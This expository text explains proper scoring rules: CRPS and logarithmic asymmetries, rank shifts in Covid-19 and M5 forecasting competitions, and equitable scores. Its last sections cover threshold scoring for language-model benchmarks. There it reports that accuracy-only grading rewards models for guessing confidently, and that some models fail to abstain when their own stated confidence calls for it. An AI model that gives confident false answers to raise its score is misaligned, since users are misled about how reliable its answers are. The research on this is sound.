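Many forecasts are about quantities, such as next week's deaths from a disease, and give a probability for every range of values. The usual score for them is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It extends the ranked probability score from a few categories to every number x, adding up the Brier penalties for F(x), the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x:

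∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx,

where y is the outcome and 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster is certain of a single value, her penalty is just the distance between that value and the outcome.

The Brier score treats overstating and understating a probability alike, but *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the CRPS treats forecasts that are too wide differently from those that are too narrow. If one forecast has twice the correct spread and another has half, the CRPS always gives the narrow one a better score. Quadratic loss, a version of the Brier score that uses probability densities, always gives the wide one a better score.

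Here are the excess penalties when tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree and both forecasters have the right average:

| Rule | Forecast too wide (2 degrees) | Forecast too narrow (0.5 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Logarithmic | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of exactly two. The excess penalty under the CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the true ones, added up over the whole scale. Stretching a graph of the truth and the narrow forecast to twice its length gives the graph of the wide forecast and the truth. This leaves the height of the gap unchanged but makes it twice as long, so the total doubles. Quadratic loss instead adds up squared gaps between densities. Stretching a density to twice its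 length halves its height, because the total probability has to stay at 1. The squared gap is then a quarter as high and twice as long, so the total halves.

The logarithmic rule follows neither pattern. For normal, exponential, gamma and several other families of distributions, it favours the forecast that is too wide. For the inverse gamma family it favours the one that is too narrow, and for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy family it favours neither. For a Poisson-distributed count with a true average of 1, it penalises a forecast average of 0.5 less than one of 2, with excess penalties of 0.193 and 0.307 respectively.

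These results depend on measuring errors as ratios. Suppose the two temperature forecasters both miss the correct standard deviation by half a degree, one saying 1.5 degrees and the other 0.5. Their CRPS excess penalties are 0.028 and 0.046, so the wider forecast scores better. The claim that the CRPS rewards overconfidence therefore needs the qualification that it applies to errors by the same factor.

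### Rank changes in real competitions

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for these effects in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which supplied forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They used weekly forecasts of deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. For every state, date and horizon, they ranked the forecasters and divided each rank by the number who submitted a forecast. They then averaged these figures for ten forecasters who scored best in an earlier evaluation.

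| Forecaster | Rank under logarithmic rule | Rank under CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The four forecasters with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic rule than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places lower. None of the eight moved in the opposite direction from their group.

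They found the same pattern in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast retail sales and the organisers published the forecasts of the best 50. The teams with the widest forecasts clearly did better under the logarithmic rule, and those with the narrowest did better under the CRPS.

Neither comparison shows which ranking is correct. Contestants in both submitted only a set of quantiles (the values that the outcome should fall below with given probabilities), so Buchweitz and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. Because the logarithmic rule depends on the density at a single point, it is probably the more sensitive of the two rules to how they did this.

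A test on climate models avoids the second problem. It compared summer temperature extremes simulated by 30 models with observations at 3,055 places, after correcting each model's average. Where a model's distribution was too wide, replacing it with one too narrow by the same factor improved the average CRPS for all 30 models. Where the distribution was too narrow, replacing it with one too wide by the same factor improved the average logarithmic score for all 30.

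Averaging over different places adds another hidden weight. Say deaths in one state are ten times as high and as variable as in another. A forecaster who makes the same relative error in both gets a CRPS penalty ten times as large in the bigger state. If her penalty in the small state is 1, her average is 5.5, while a rival who makes the same forecast there and skips the big state averages 1. Under the logarithmic rule the two would tie, and under quadratic loss she would win. Skipping was common, since only 28 of the 71 forecasters in one evaluation of the Hub had submitted full forecasts for at least 60 per cent of the weeks.

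Ranking forecasters separately on each task, as in the table, stops the biggest states from dominating. But a prize for rank isn't proper, even if the ranks are based on proper penalties. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 0.7, and the one with the lower Brier penalty wins. If both report 0.7, they tie. If one reports 0.71, she wins whenever it rains, so by her own estimate she has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Ranks are a reasonable way to summarise forecasts already made, but announcing a prize for rank in advance gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

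### Hedging when conditions may have changed

Buchweitz and colleagues also argue that forecasters can gain by "hedging" under a proper rule. They use the word for any departure from an honest opinion that protects a forecaster if she is wrong, so moving to a bolder forecast can count as hedging.

Suppose a forecaster knows for certain from past records that the time between storms had an exponential distribution with an average of one week. She suspects that the climate has changed since, but doesn't know by how much. She thinks the average is as likely to have risen by any given factor as to have fallen by it. She has to report an exponential distribution and can choose only its average. The best average to report is not one week, although that seems the natural choice.

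For example, if the new average is equally likely to be two weeks or half a week, these are the best reports:

| Rule | Best average to report | Expected excess penalty for reporting 1 week | For the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.25 weeks | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| CRPS | 1.14 weeks | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| Quadratic | 0.88 weeks | 0.125 | 0.121 |

The CRPS now pushes her towards a wider forecast, although it favoured the narrow one before. The earlier comparison varied the forecast against a fixed truth, and this one does the reverse. She moves towards whichever true distribution would bring the larger penalty for a mistake, which is the wide one under the CRPS and the narrow one under quadratic loss.

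This is consistent with the definition of propriety. She gains from misreporting because she can't report what she believes, like the forecaster in the previous section who had only two grades of warning. If she thinks that two weeks and half a week are equally likely, her credences about the next storm are an even mixture of two exponential distributions. Reporting that mixture would give an expected CRPS excess penalty of 0.1125, lower than any single exponential would.

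Buchweitz and colleagues would answer that a forecaster who knows nothing about the size of the change has no such mixture to report. A follower of Savage would say that she still has credences about the size, however vague, and should use them. Either way, an organiser can remove most of the temptation by accepting distributions of any shape. A forecaster who fits a standard formula to old data has more reason to worry, because the scoring rule will affect which way she should adjust the formula.

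### Equitable scores

Meteorologists have argued that a rule should also be equitable, meaning that every constant forecast has the same expected score when the weather follows its long-run frequencies. This seems fair, because saying the same thing every day takes no skill, but it badly weakens a rule. The Brier score isn't equitable. If it rains on 10 per cent of days, always saying 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.09 and always saying 0.5 has one of 0.25. Winkler's rule isn't equitable either, because the baseline scores better than any other constant forecast.

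Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, construct equitable rules for probability forecasts. For a yes-or-no event with a long-run frequency of c, their rule has only two penalties above zero:

- c if the forecast is above c and the event doesn't happen
- 1 − c if the forecast is c or lower and the event happens.

If it rains on 10 per cent of days, the penalty is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss. A forecaster who always says 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.1 on the 90 per cent of days without rain, and one who always says 0.05 receives a penalty of 0.9 on the 10 per cent with rain. Both average 0.09 per day, as equitability requires.

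The rule is right-or-wrong scoring with its cut-off at the long-run frequency, so it is proper but not strictly proper. An equitable rule must give a forecaster whose credence equals the long-run frequency the same expected penalty whatever she reports. A strictly proper rule must give her a lower expected penalty for reporting that credence than for any other report, so no equitable rule can be strictly proper.

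Jolliffe and Stephenson showed in 2008 that a sufficiently smooth rule for yes-or-no events can't be both equitable and proper. This is because the expected penalty for someone with credence c who reports b has slope (b − c)w(b). For all reports to have the same expected penalty, this slope must be zero everywhere, so w(b) must be zero at every b except c. A smooth rule would then penalise every report equally. Taggart and Loveday avoid this by letting the penalty jump at c.

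The drawback is that the rule ignores everything about a forecast except which side of c it is on. Suppose that over 100 days, the chance of rain is 0.4 on 20 days and 0.025 on the other 80, and it rains on 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80.

| Forecasts on the two kinds of day | Equitable rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.025 (correct) | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| 0.11 and 0.09 (very timid) | 0.03 | 0.088 |
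| 0.99 and 0 (very bold) | 0.03 | 0.138 |

The bold forecaster's Brier score is worse than the 0.09 she would have scored by forecasting 0.1 every day, but under the equitable rule she ties with someone who knew the exact chances.

The same weakness affects forecasts of quantities. Suppose daily temperatures have a long-run average of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster believes tomorrow's temperature follows a distribution with an average of 28 and a standard deviation of 4. Taggart and Loveday's theorem implies that she can instead report an average of 32 and a standard deviation of 1 and expect the same score as for reporting what she believes. The theorem covers any report in which each quantile is on the same side of the corresponding long-run quantile as her own.

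Equitable rules penalise opposite mistakes very unequally, and as with Winkler's rule, the ratio depends on the climate. Where it rains on 1 per cent of days, the penalty for a miss is 99 times the penalty for a false alarm. When forecasters have to name a single category, the forecast with the best expected score can be a strange one. The SEEPS score, which many centres use to evaluate rainfall forecasts from both physics-based and AI models, is equitable and has three categories: dry, light and heavy. Suppose a forecaster gives these categories probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. To get the best expected score, she should forecast "dry" where 30 per cent of days are dry and "light" where 50 per cent are. Where 80 per cent of days are dry, she should forecast "heavy", although she thinks heavy rain has only a 10 per cent chance.

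### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Tests of language models often have a cut-off too, though their designers seldom state it. Most tests ask questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. A model scores zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise its score but never lower it.

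They propose stating a threshold t in the question and grading as follows, with higher scores better:

- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for abstaining
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

A wrong answer loses 3 points if the threshold t is 0.75, and 9 points if t is 0.9. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gave a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

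A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only if p is above t.

| Chance that the answer is right | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right should answer when t is 0.75 and abstain when t is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. They recommend stating the rule in the prompt, a practice they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in an exam.

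The model's choice of whether to answer is like the ski resort's choice of whether to open. The score therefore shows only whether the model acts as though its confidence is above t. Suppose two models each answer all 100 questions and get 80 right. The first is 80 per cent confident in every answer, and the second is certain of every answer. At t = 0.75 both score 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points, so the scores don't show that the second is badly overconfident. To learn more, a tester can repeat the question with different thresholds. If a model answers at 0.75 and abstains at 0.9, its confidence is between the two. Averaging the score over all thresholds gives a proper reward for stated confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

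The threshold also affects which model scores higher. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers 50, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

Model A scores higher than model B at any threshold below 0.3 and lower at any threshold above it. At 0.9, a program that always abstained would tie with B. Kalai and colleagues report a real case from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

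They also tested a simple remedy for false answers on four newer models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason not to adopt it.

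### Objections to threshold scoring

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that t is difficult to choose. Ideally the penalty would match the harm done by a wrong answer, but the preprint calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Announcing a threshold makes the test fair to the model but does not ensure that the threshold suits any particular user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes the related point that training with a fixed penalty prepares a model for only one threshold.

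An incentive to abstain also does little for a model that can't estimate when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper cautions that the rule doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. A poor score could therefore mean that the model's estimates were poor, or that they were good but the model didn't use the stated penalty when deciding whether to answer.

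*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers step by step. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, and so did its usefulness for telling good answers from bad ones. But the models failed to abstain when their stated confidence called for it, and they would have scored higher if they had.

A model's abstentions can still reflect its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 trials with the older model GPT-4o without giving it a threshold. The model's confidence, estimated from the probabilities it gave to its answers, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or other features did. A model can abstain mostly on its least certain answers and still fail to abstain more often when the stakes rise. Threshold scores at a single t can't separate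 these abilities, so testers should also ask for a stated confidence and grade it with a strictly proper rule.

### What current benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks for language models and found that the vast majority grade answers only as right or wrong. OpenAI, where Kalai works, also says in its post *Why language models hallucinate* that accuracy-only scoreboards dominate, and it proposes penalising confident errors more than uncertainty. One recent exception is a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The forecasting sites Good Judgement Open and Metaculus do better, since their Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper.

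| Measure | What it rewards | Proper? | Unequal penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | always answering | yes, but it reveals nothing about confidence | yes: only abstaining can cost anything |
| Net score | answering if confidence is above 0.5 | yes, not strictly | no |
| Open rubric with t = 0.75 | answering if confidence is above 0.75 | yes, not strictly | yes: 3 to 1 against wrong answers |
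| Brier score of stated confidence | honest confidence | strictly | no |
| Logarithmic score of stated confidence | honest confidence | strictly, unless clipped | no |
| Calibration error | stated confidence that matches the success rate | no, since a forecaster can move forecasts between groups | depends on the version |

The first row shows that benchmark designers already use unequal penalties. Under accuracy grading, a model that abstains when it would have been right loses a point, while a model that answers wrongly loses nothing, since abstaining would also have scored zero. Adding a penalty for errors therefore changes an existing asymmetry.

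Whatever threshold a benchmark uses, it should publish the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each model. Readers can then calculate the score at any other threshold, as in the comparison of models A and B. If the prompt stated a threshold, the calculated score may be wrong, because a model that adjusts its answers to the threshold would have abstained on different questions under another one. For such a model, the benchmark needs to run the test at several thresholds and publish the counts for each.
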